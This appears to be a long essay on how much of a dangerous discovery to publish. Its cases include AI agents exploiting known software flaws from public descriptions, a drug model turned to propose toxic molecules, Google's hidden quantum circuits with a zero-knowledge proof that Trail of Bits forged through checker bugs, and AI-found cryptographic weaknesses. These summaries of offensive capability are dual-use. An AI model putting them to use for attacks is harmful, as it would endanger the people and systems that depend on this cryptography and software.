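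The reassurance of 2014 was also slightly too strong. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) note in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* that neutralising this toxin took about 500 times as much antitoxin as neutralising an ordinary type A toxin. They calculate that one vial might not be enough for some patients. Two of them, Arnon and Jason Barash, had reported the toxin in 2013, so they had some stake in showing that it was unusual. Their calculation still gives doctors a reason to plan for repeat doses. Doctors would have had that warning earlier if outside laboratories had been able to start work in 2011.

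### How much an AI can fill in

In 2012, participants at a WHO meeting worried that a knowledgeable scientist could reconstruct the details the authors had removed. A capable AI gives many more readers some of the knowledge needed to do this.

The clearest measurements come from software. In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 publicly known software flaws. The agent could search the web, so it was not contained. It exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) when it had the public description of each, and one (7%) when it did not. These descriptions typically name the program and the kind of flaw but contain no working attack, so they resemble what a reviewer might publish after redacting a report.

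In 2025, Zhun Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a larger test, CyberGym, from 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. An agent gets a short description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The best agent in the original study succeeded about 12% of the time. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. Triggering a flaw is easier than using it to take over a machine, and CyberGym's scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 result. But within about a year, the best reported agents went from rarely succeeding with a description and the code to succeeding most of the time.

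The 2024 agent could do very little without a description, so publishing one made a large difference. Publishing a description helps attackers less if their models can find flaws unaided, as Mythos Preview did, but it still saves them the search.

These results probably don't carry over to biology. An agent filling a gap in a software report can try hundreds of guesses and see at once whether each one works, whereas someone filling a gap in a biology paper has to test each guess in a laboratory. Participants at a 250-person National Academies workshop on publishing computational biology, held in April 2025, noted that AI has made biological design much more accessible, but that making a harmful biological agent still typically takes specialised knowledge, resources and a laboratory. They were discussing the models of early 2025, so their point about knowledge is probably more out of date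 than their point about laboratories.

An earlier case shows that redaction can hide little when the missing material comes from a computer. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including some known chemical weapons. Nobody made the new molecules, so it is unclear how many would be poisonous. The researchers published a warning but withheld the molecules. Most of the value came from alerting people who had never considered the risk. The researchers admitted that deleting the list would not erase the knowledge of how to produce it again. Withholding it mainly stopped people who couldn't run such a model themselves.

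Developers can also redact a model's training data. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that the model remained largely as useful but got worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus will thrive. That made it less valuable to people developing vaccines. Further training on the missing kind of data can restore at least some of the lost ability, so the omission offers less protection once anyone can download and retrain the model.

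A company with a contained agent can test a redaction in a way the bird flu board couldn't, by giving the redacted paper to a fresh copy of the agent, still inside the container, and seeing how much of the missing detail the copy recovers. This would replace a guess about q with a measurement, at least for material that the company can check by computer. If the copy recovers the detail in an afternoon, the redaction gives little protection. If the copy fails, the result holds only for that model, and outsiders may soon have a better one.

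### Whether buying time is enough

The argument against redaction is that it only delays the danger, because the hazard that remains after redaction rises as AI models improve. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University similarly warned at the workshop that information released as low-risk can become high-risk later.

One reply is that the delay gives defenders time to prepare. If attackers need eight months to fill the gaps and defenders need six to prepare, the defence is ready first. If attackers need only two months, defenders are exposed for four. The delay helps only if somebody is working on a defence and has the missing details, which is why the route for sharing those details mattered so much in both biology cases. In the botulinum case, nobody is known to have misused the toxin, but for at least two years the laboratories best placed to test a defence couldn't start.

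The other reply is that most would-be attackers are not very capable, and every extra step stops some of them. One speaker at the workshop described layers of small obstacles as "death by a thousand paper cuts" for people with bad intentions. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* makes the related point that even with the bird flu methods published, anyone trying to modify the virus would have needed more knowledge and skill.

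Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups could misuse a complete report and 10 of them could also fill the gaps in a redacted one. Redaction stops the other 90. If AI help raises the 10 to 60, redacting a few pages still stops 40. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one group can do. If the report describes a flaw in shop software and each group robs only a few shops, stopping 40 groups might prevent close to 40% of the thefts. If it describes a virus that could start a pandemic, one success among the remaining 60 could be catastrophic. Those 60 are also the more capable groups, so redaction removes less than 40% of the danger.

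The board seems to have had something like this in mind when it looked back on the bird flu case in November 2012. It listed four signs that a flu paper might need restricting: the work produces a more dangerous virus, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are lacking, and misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skill. The board warned that the last sign would change as technology spread. AI makes misuse easier for people who lack expertise, though not for people who lack a laboratory. More papers would therefore show the last sign today than in 2012, including some that reviewers have already cleared.

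Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised a practical objection to staged release. He said a person either has access to a biological design tool or doesn't, and the developer loses control once anybody has it. Documents are better suited to redaction than tools are, because a reviewer can remove one part and leave the rest readable. The most useful parts to remove are those a reader could recover only by experiment, such as measurements that took months in a laboratory. Removing parts a reader could work out from the remaining text, such as the withheld Yang–Mills explanation, gives much less protection.

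## Announcing a result without its method

A reviewer who writes an abstracted summary instead of redacting the paper can choose how much of the result to reveal. The table shows this for the earlier hypothetical flaw in a program for opening compressed files. It starts with the vaguest possible announcement, and each row adds to the ones above it.

| What the summary adds | What a defender can do | What an attacker gains |
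|---|---|---|
| An agent found a flaw in some widely used program | Switch on automatic updates and keep staff available | Almost nothing |
| The flaw is in this program | Find every machine that runs it and ask the maintainer about a repair | A place to search |
| A stranger can take over the computer | Decide whether to remove the program today or wait | A reason to search |
| The attack needs one file and an ordinary laptop | Judge who could carry it out, and how soon | A target to aim for |
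| The program mishandles long file names | Block suspicious files and check similar programs for the same mistake | Much of the method |

The last row is usually the dangerous one, because the GPT-4 agent in the University of Illinois tests exploited most of its targets when given descriptions at about that level of detail. The importance of the other rows depends on the field. Software attacks usually take very little computing power, so few users need to know the amount, but people who run cryptographic systems plan years ahead based on how much computing power an attack would take.

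### Project Zero's early notices

In July 2025, Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies, began a trial policy of publishing early notices about the flaws it finds. The team reports a flaw privately, then publishes a notice within about a week. The notice names the vendor or open-source project and the affected product, and gives the date of the report and the date the vendor's 90-day deadline expires. Tim Willis, who announced the policy, described the notice as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Technical details and demonstrations stay private until the deadline.

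The policy also covers Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind to find flaws. Willis doesn't say whether Big Sleep works in isolation, but the notice would look the same either way.

The notice is mainly for other manufacturers. When a chip maker fixes a driver, owners of phones with that chip remain exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in its own update. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees the notice can start asking the chip maker about a fix months before the details come out.

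It is hard to tell whether this works. Google Project Zero keeps a public list of the notices, and on 3 November 2026 it had 44 reports from that year still open within their deadlines and six overdue. The list has a column for the date a fix first reached a user's device, but the entry is "unknown" for about four in five of the fixed flaws, so it isn't yet possible to tell from the list whether the gap has shrunk.

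In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors to patch quickly, but thought that a notice with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products. Five of the six overdue flaws on the list were in Android or Google's Pixel phones, which partly counters that last complaint. But 33 of the 44 open reports had gone to Apple, and Google decides which products its team examines.

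### Trusting a result that nobody else has seen

Project Zero's announcements require little trust because the details normally follow within months. A reviewer who never intends to publish the method needs another way to convince people. Two cryptographic tools help in quite different ways.

The older idea is to commit to a secret now and reveal it later. A reader of *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a post by the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson, recalled that Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later. A hash commitment serves the same purpose much better. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same number, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical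 way to recover the text from the number, or to find two texts with the same number.

The author computes a hash of the secret report and publishes only the hash. When the report comes out, anyone can hash it and compare the two hashes. If they match, the report existed in exactly that form when the author published the hash.

A hash doesn't show that the report is correct, since an author can hash a wrong proof too. An author can also hash ten conflicting predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. A public ledger, such as the one in which Anthropic lists hashes of its models' unpublished findings, makes this harder to hide. If the hidden text is short, a reader may be able to guess it. Someone who suspects that it is the name of one of a thousand programs can hash all thousand names and look for a match. An author can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text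 before hashing it.

A zero-knowledge proof gives outsiders something they can use immediately. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post from a security company, explains the idea with a toy program that adds two secret numbers and prints the total. The steps are as follows:

1. The prover publishes the program, so that everyone can read what it checks.
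2. The prover runs it on the secret input, say 2 and 3, inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that records every step of the calculation.
3. The virtual machine converts the record into a short mathematical proof that this program, given some input, really did print 5.
4. Anyone can check the proof in a moment, but can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

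For a dangerous discovery, the secret input is the discovery and the program is a test it has to pass. The proof shows that the prover has something that passes, but not that the test was the right one or that the test program has no bugs. Outsiders also can't learn from the discovery or look for ways to improve it.

### Google's hidden circuits

Google used both tools in March 2026 for research done by people, not by a contained agent. The research concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. Each user signs messages with a private key, and others check the signature with a matching public key. An ordinary computer cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A large quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one large enough.

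How soon someone could build a quantum computer that breaks current cryptography depends partly on how large and fast the machine has to be. Researchers measure this in logical qubits, which are the machine's working memory after error correction, and Toffoli gates, the basic operations that largely determine the running time. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI (2026) recalls that about a year earlier he had found a way to cut the resources needed for the attack roughly tenfold. He wanted to publish the method, as he had with similar improvements before. Others objected that if such machines were only a few years away, some companies would not replace their cryptography in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the resources the attack needs but withhold the circuits, which are the step-by-step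 instructions for carrying it out.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated the resources needed for two versions of a quantum attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the previous estimate. The faster version would take about 18 minutes, but the attacker could do half the work before seeing the public key. The rest would take about nine minutes, slightly less than Bitcoin takes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to forge a transaction before the real one was recorded.

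Babbush and colleagues thought defenders needed these numbers, because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off preparing for it. They also worried that an alarming estimate with no evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on it, so they added a proof. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say that Google also consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to follow the same practice.

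The proof covers point addition, the most computationally demanding step in the attack, on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Google's test program reads the secret circuit and publishes its hash. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's bytes, so Google could not simply pick easy ones. Then it simulates the circuit on every input, counts the qubits and gates, and stops without producing a proof if any answer is wrong or either count exceeds the stated limit. The proof therefore shows that the circuit with the published hash passed these tests. If Google ever releases the circuit, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one.

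The number of tests determines how much the proof guarantees. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most:

(1 − 0.01)^9024 ≈ 2^−130

That is far too small for anyone to beat by luck, so outsiders can be confident that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors, so the circuit doesn't have to be right every time.

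The full attack performs 28 point additions. Each one also needs about 197,000 gates to look up numbers in a table, which brings the total for the low-qubit version to roughly 28 × 2.9 million, or 81 million gates. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that the proof does not cover this last calculation or how errors build up over the 28 additions. If each addition had a 1% chance of error, the attack would fail at most about 28% of the time, and the attacker would then have to run it again, which hardly changes the threat. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits is less certain, because it assumes that engineers can keep error rates low on a machine far bigger than any that exists.

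### A better proof of nothing

In April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits forged a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. The forgery passed Google's check because it exploited two bugs Ryan had found in the test program.

Every operation in a circuit file has a code number from 0 to 17. The program didn't check that the numbers were in that range, probably because extra checks make a proof take more computation to generate. Ryan found that certain invalid numbers made the program skip the part that counts a Toffoli gate and go straight to the part that carries it out, so nearly six million gates counted as zero.

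The program also failed to check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. Ryan could therefore reset a qubit to zero by using it for all three. A real quantum circuit cannot reset a qubit this way because its operations have to be reversible. He no longer had to write a quantum circuit, but he still needed clever arithmetic to get the size down. He finished with 1,164 qubits, compared with Google's 1,175.

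A claim of zero gates would have made any specialist suspicious, but Ryan could have chosen a more believable figure. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. As Trail of Bits puts it, a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published its test program with thorough instructions. A company that hid both the test and the discovery would be asking people to trust a proof that nobody could inspect.

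### The secret comes out

On 1 June 2026, about two months after Google's paper, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria on matching the hidden circuits. Schrottenloher published both the design and the code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits use slightly more qubits than Google's and about 10% fewer gates.

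| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit version (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit version (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, low-gate version (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate version (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Best contest entry (July) | 1,151 | 1.3 million |

The contest in the last row was a public challenge to shrink the same circuit, and more than a hundred people entered with the help of AI agents. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by 26 July the contestants had cut the product of qubits and gates to half of Google's best figure. The comparison is not quite fair, because the contest set an easier version of the task. A variant adapted to the real attack needs 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, which is still below Google's numbers.

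The contest also showed that a circuit can pass all 9,024 tests and still get some inputs wrong. Since the tests depend on the circuit file, contestants could change a meaningless number in the file to get a new set of tests, and repeat this until their circuit passed. The adapted variant gets about 0.2% of random inputs wrong, which would normally mean around 17 failures in 9,024 tests. This doesn't weaken Google's guarantee, which allows for errors of up to 1%.

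### Gidney's reasons for giving up on secrecy

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. In his post he concluded that hiding the circuits had negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and that Google should "just publish openly". He gave several reasons, some with much better evidence than others.

The best supported explanation is that Google's earlier papers revealed the method. Point addition requires division, and quantum circuits usually divide with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks a pair of numbers step by step. Unlike an ordinary computer, which can discard each step, a quantum computer has to be able to reverse every step, so earlier circuits used hundreds of qubits to keep track of them. In October 2025 a Google team that included Gidney published *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, about an algorithm unrelated to breaking elliptic curves.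 It explained how to run Euclid's algorithm while recording only the choices made along the way, and then replay those choices on a second pair of numbers. This saves space and avoids several multiplications. Schrottenloher took his main idea from that paper and adapted it from polynomials to whole numbers. Gidney says the team knew that anybody could make that adaptation.

Gidney also blames the attention that the announcement drew. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks announcing a secret could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest, which he describes as a direct consequence of Google's paper, supports this. But Schrottenloher, who broke the secret, was a specialist who had already co-written a paper on reducing the qubits needed for this attack, and the contestants made one of their largest savings by adopting the design he had published.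 It is also unclear how much of the attention was due to the secrecy, since a nearly 20-fold improvement in an attack on Bitcoin would have attracted plenty of people even if Google had published everything.

Knowing that a solution exists can also make it easier to find. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Aaronson had similarly doubted on 1 April that the proof would help much once other groups knew a smaller circuit was possible. One of his readers cited a 2017 attack on a conventional encryption system. Its discoverers announced it without the details, and someone else worked them out within a week. Google announced that a solution existed and also gave exact qubit and gate counts, which rivals could aim for.

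But this knowledge mostly helps people who are already close to a solution. Ryan also knew that a solution existed, and he correctly identified the obstacle, the extra qubit that earlier circuits needed for each of about 512 steps, but he didn't find a way around it. In the botulinum case, too, knowing about the toxin was not enough without the bacteria.

Gidney's remaining reason is that criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten. Nobody is known to have threatened Google's researchers, and there is little motive to do so while no machine can run the circuits. The concern would be more serious for a software attack that works today. If a company's AI agent made the discovery, the more likely danger is that hackers would learn from the announcement that there is something worth stealing and take it from the company's computers. This argument doesn't favour open publication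 over silence, since either would avoid the problem.

### What two months were worth

Google's approach arguably succeeded. Defenders received the warning immediately and acted on it without the circuits. On 7 April Cloudflare (2026), which handles a large amount of web traffic, announced that it would finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029. Symbolic Software told its clients to build quantum resistance into all new systems. Neither needed to know how the attack worked, because the remedy is to replace elliptic-curve cryptography whatever the circuit looks like. In the formula, r was close to 1 for these readers.

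Besides Google's paper, Cloudflare cited an estimate that a company called Oratomic published the same day for a different kind of quantum computer. Cloudflare considered Oratomic's result the bigger breakthrough. It would presumably have reacted the same way if Google had published the circuits too, so its decision is good evidence for the value of announcing the numbers but little evidence about the value of hiding the method.

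Researchers lost more. Symbolic Software complained that outsiders could verify the one claim Google had chosen to prove, but could not check the design for mistakes or improve it. In *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Marin Ivezic (2026) thinks Schrottenloher's open circuits were what security teams had needed in March. That seems too strong, given how quickly Cloudflare moved, but the open circuits let other people check the estimate and then lower it.

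Hiding the circuits probably prevented nothing in those two months, since no attacker had a machine that could run them. Two months is also a small part of the years defenders need to replace cryptography. Gidney is right about this case. But the delay did little harm, and Google could not have known in March that a reconstruction would arrive so soon.

Two months of secrecy would help far more with a flaw that somebody can repair quickly. Google's secret lasted 63 days by Ivezic's count, and vendors repaired about two-thirds of the fixed flaws on Project Zero's 2026 list in less time than that. This share leaves out flaws that were still open, so it overstates how quickly vendors make repairs. An attacker with a good AI model might reconstruct a software flaw within hours from a summary as detailed as the last row of the table. But if a zero-knowledge proof could persuade a sceptical vendor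 to start work, and the secret then lasted two months, many repairs would be ready before it got out.

Others may draw a different lesson than Gidney did. Ivezic's *The Coming CRQC Blackout* predicts that lawyers and security officials will conclude from the 63 days that partial disclosure fails, and will choose silence over openness. A laboratory that publishes nothing gives rivals no target and no hints. Ivezic is a consultant who sells advice on this subject, and he admits that he can't verify the rumours of withheld results that prompted the article, but the incentive he describes is real. He also warns that once people expect the best results to be secret, frauds can use secrecy as an excuse for having no evidence. He proposes demanding a demonstration, such as a valid signature made without the private key. A zero-knowledge proof can serve a similar purpose when the discovery is a design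 that nobody can run yet.

### Agents that write many related papers

Google's two papers dealt with different problems, and a reviewer who saw only the first would have had no reason to stop it. When an AI system writes hundreds of papers, as OpenAI's did, those papers are likely to share techniques. A contained agent that discovers a dangerous attack may already have used the key step in a harmless paper on another subject. If the reviewer withholds the attack but announces that it exists and releases the harmless paper, readers will know that the attack is possible and have the key step for it.

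Reviewers who check papers one at a time will miss this. 722 manuscripts form about 260,000 pairs, too many for people to compare. A keyword search wouldn't help much either. In Google's case, one paper was about polynomials and the other about points on a curve, and the connection was a trick for saving memory.

The operator of a contained agent has an advantage over Google's team, because the agent's log records the steps that led to the result. A reviewer can use the log to list the techniques the dangerous result depends on, then have a model search for each one in everything already released or awaiting release. In the reconstruction test from the previous section, the fresh copy of the agent should get all the related papers an outsider could read, including those by other groups, in addition to the summary.

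If the copy succeeds, protecting one secret may mean holding back many useful papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack would do 300 units of harm if someone reconstructed it, and that twelve harmless papers, each worth 15 units, share its key step. Releasing the papers raises the chance of reconstruction from 30% to 80%, which adds 150 units of expected harm. Withholding them loses 180 units of value, so the reviewer should release them and expect someone to reconstruct the attack. If the attack would do 600 units of harm, releasing the papers would add 300 units of expected harm, and the reviewer should hold them back.

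The order of release also matters. Gidney seems to have found his improvement before the October paper came out, so Google could have noticed the overlap before publishing. By the time the company decided to hide the circuits, the paper explaining the trick was already public. An agent's operator could avoid this by holding each batch of papers until the agent has finished working on related problems, although that would also delay harmless papers to guard against a danger that may never arise.

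## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography: what was published and withheld in 2026

AI models found new weaknesses in cryptography several times in 2026, and the companies running them released different amounts of detail. In July, Anthropic published two attacks in full. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems or describe the methods.

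These cases involve three kinds of cryptography. RSA, which secures much of banking and the web, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the target of Google's hidden circuits, does similar jobs with shorter keys. A large quantum computer would break both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The two main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

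### July: a signature scheme and a weakened cipher

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found. The first is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme not yet in use. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of the model collaborated in a sandbox with mathematical software and published papers, while a researcher who was not a lattice specialist helped mostly with organisation. Anthropic does not say whether the sandbox was cut off from the internet.

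The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. It reduced the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK's smallest keys from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Breaking larger keys is still far from feasible. For the middle size, Anthropic estimates that the number of operations fell from 2^150 to 2^108 (The Hacker News, 2026).

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the paper with demonstration code, and the news went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers then withdrew HAWK from the competition. Full release was the right choice because an attack on a scheme that nobody uses poses almost no hazard, and the details let the designers confirm the problem before HAWK could become a standard.

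The second attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. The model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still need the encrypted form of 2^105 chosen messages, which nobody could collect. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct.

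Anthropic also published its researcher's prompts and the model's reasoning when it reached the key idea. The researcher mostly urged the model not to give up or settle for an easier target. These records help other researchers repeat the work. If the attack were dangerous, the records might be as useful to an attacker as the mathematics, because someone with a similar model could run the same search.

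In July, Anthropic published only headline figures for some of the model's results and promised the details later. The model had found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the LEA cipher, with the attack running in under an hour on a desktop computer, and another on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. Anthropic withheld the details because the results had not been checked enough, not because they were dangerous, since neither attack works on the full cipher. Its researchers also asked what people should do if a model found a flaw in cryptography already in use. They had no answer yet and wanted universities, governments and companies to help find one.

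### November: old RSA keys and new lattices

In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), AI agents guided by human experts found them within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

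The remedy for both has existed for years. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* notes that the minimum acceptable RSA key rose to 2048 bits in 2014, so anyone still using 1024 bits is more than a decade behind. Known methods were already getting close to breaking 1024-bit keys. In September, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge in about ten days on thousands of powerful chips, without finding a faster method. News of further weaknesses therefore adds little danger for systems that follow current rules, but it matters more for old equipment whose owners can't change the keys.

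Anthropic's four papers of 30 November dealt with the lattice-based schemes meant to replace older public-key cryptography. Unreleased Claude models had found the results, and Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government. The main paper contains a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said in its announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, that it had tested whether the method could be extended into a practical threat and found that it could not.

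An attack whose running time grows more slowly with key size is faster in theory, but it can be useless in practice if real keys are too small for it to overtake older attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes a million times n^3. At n = 20, the old attack takes about a million steps and the new one takes 8 billion. At n = 60, the old attack takes about a billion billion steps and the new one takes 216 billion. Real lattice keys are small enough that the old attacks are still faster.

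The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra regularity that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA compact. Cryptographers needed both the good and the bad news in the release to decide which designs to develop next.

### From rumour to warning

The lattice papers probably caused alarm mainly because people heard that something was coming several days before they could read them.

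On 25 November Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were withholding cryptographic discoveries. *Nature* published a speculative story the next day. Over the following weekend a rumour spread that an American laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the version of RSA that banks and websites rely on. Elon Musk said he had heard it from a few people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into it. No laboratory had claimed this, and the rumour did not prove true.

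The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, a Reuters report, describes two events on 29 November that increased the speculation. An Anthropic engineer drew attention to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of cryptographers preparing to review code-breaking discoveries. Hours later, an organiser of a workshop at MIT changed the title of a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Both were signs that experts were handling a result with care, but many people thought they pointed to a catastrophe.

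On the same day Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title. He did not include the random string that would have protected the title from guessing, and somebody had recovered it by 7:10 the next morning. The title was about quantum algorithms for lattices and did not mention RSA.

Anthropic published the papers that evening, and CIRG, which had more than 20 members, released its assessment. The group found that the attack fell far short of compromising the NIST standards and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Stopping would leave people on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. CIRG member Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said that running the algorithm against lattice schemes would take an unrealistic amount of computing resources, according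 to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American classified systems and also breaks foreign codes, told the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. For about two days before that, the scare had seemed to be about a harmless theorem. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

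That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice. In La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", but would not give all the details yet. NIST followed on 3 December with a short statement that named no algorithms.

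In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software patch can't remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

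Anthropic was involved in three of the year's four releases and treated each one differently.

| | HAWK and AES, July | Lattices, 30 November | Undisclosed weaknesses, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told first | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| Published | Papers, code for HAWK, the model's reasoning on AES | Papers and proofs | That the weaknesses exist, and the remedy |
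| Held back | Other attacks that still needed checking | Perhaps some less important results | Methods, exact dates and the names of the systems |
| Practical use | None, since HAWK was not in use and the AES was a weakened version | None at real key sizes | No immediate threat to the public, but the systems are in use |

Anthropic generally published attacks in full when they threatened nothing people use, and withheld nearly everything about attacks that threatened systems in use. The lattice papers are the awkward case, because a few weeks of private review was enough to start a panic about a result that was safe to publish.

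### Guessing from the remedy

The agencies had not named the weak systems, but outsiders began to work them out the same day. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, went through the advisory line by line in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). The NSA had told operators to list the algorithms they use and to check for certain ones in particular. Its description of these covers the common 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, which much of the internet uses, but not RSA. As stopgaps, the NSA accepted 3,072-bit RSA and a larger curve, P-384.

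Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would be little threat without progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies had not mentioned any such progress.

His reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA did not say anyone had broken the listed algorithms, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software made a similar objection. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list about ten years earlier, so outsiders can learn very little from its omission this time.

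Then Bruce Schneier added a note to a blog post saying a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken. He warned that cryptographers may call a system broken when an attack needs less computation than the system's designers promised, even if it still needs too much for anyone to carry out. Prince gave the broader advice to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. By 5 December neither the government nor the two companies had confirmed any of this.

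People who can't move to post-quantum cryptography at once need to know which older systems are safe to use in the meantime, but a list of acceptable stopgaps also suggests which systems are not acceptable. The agencies faced this problem, as will any reviewer writing this kind of summary. If the NSA had only told everyone to replace all older cryptography, it would have given attackers less of a hint but left operators to choose their own stopgaps, possibly bad ones.

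### What people did with the warning

Several large organisations brought their plans forward within days.

| Organisation | Change | Told what the models had found? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Fully post-quantum in 2027 instead of 2029 | Briefed, in how much detail is unclear |
| Google (Chrome) | Stops trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 | Unclear |
| Mozilla (Firefox) | Prefers P-384 to smaller curves where post-quantum keys are unavailable, and is planning to move away from P-256 | No |
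| OpenAI and Anthropic | Own systems moved by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later | Found the weaknesses |

Cloudflare (2026) gave AI-accelerated research as the reason for its new date. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) concerns certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity. After the deadline, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an authority with a P-256 key. Site owners can avoid the warning by getting a certificate from another authority.

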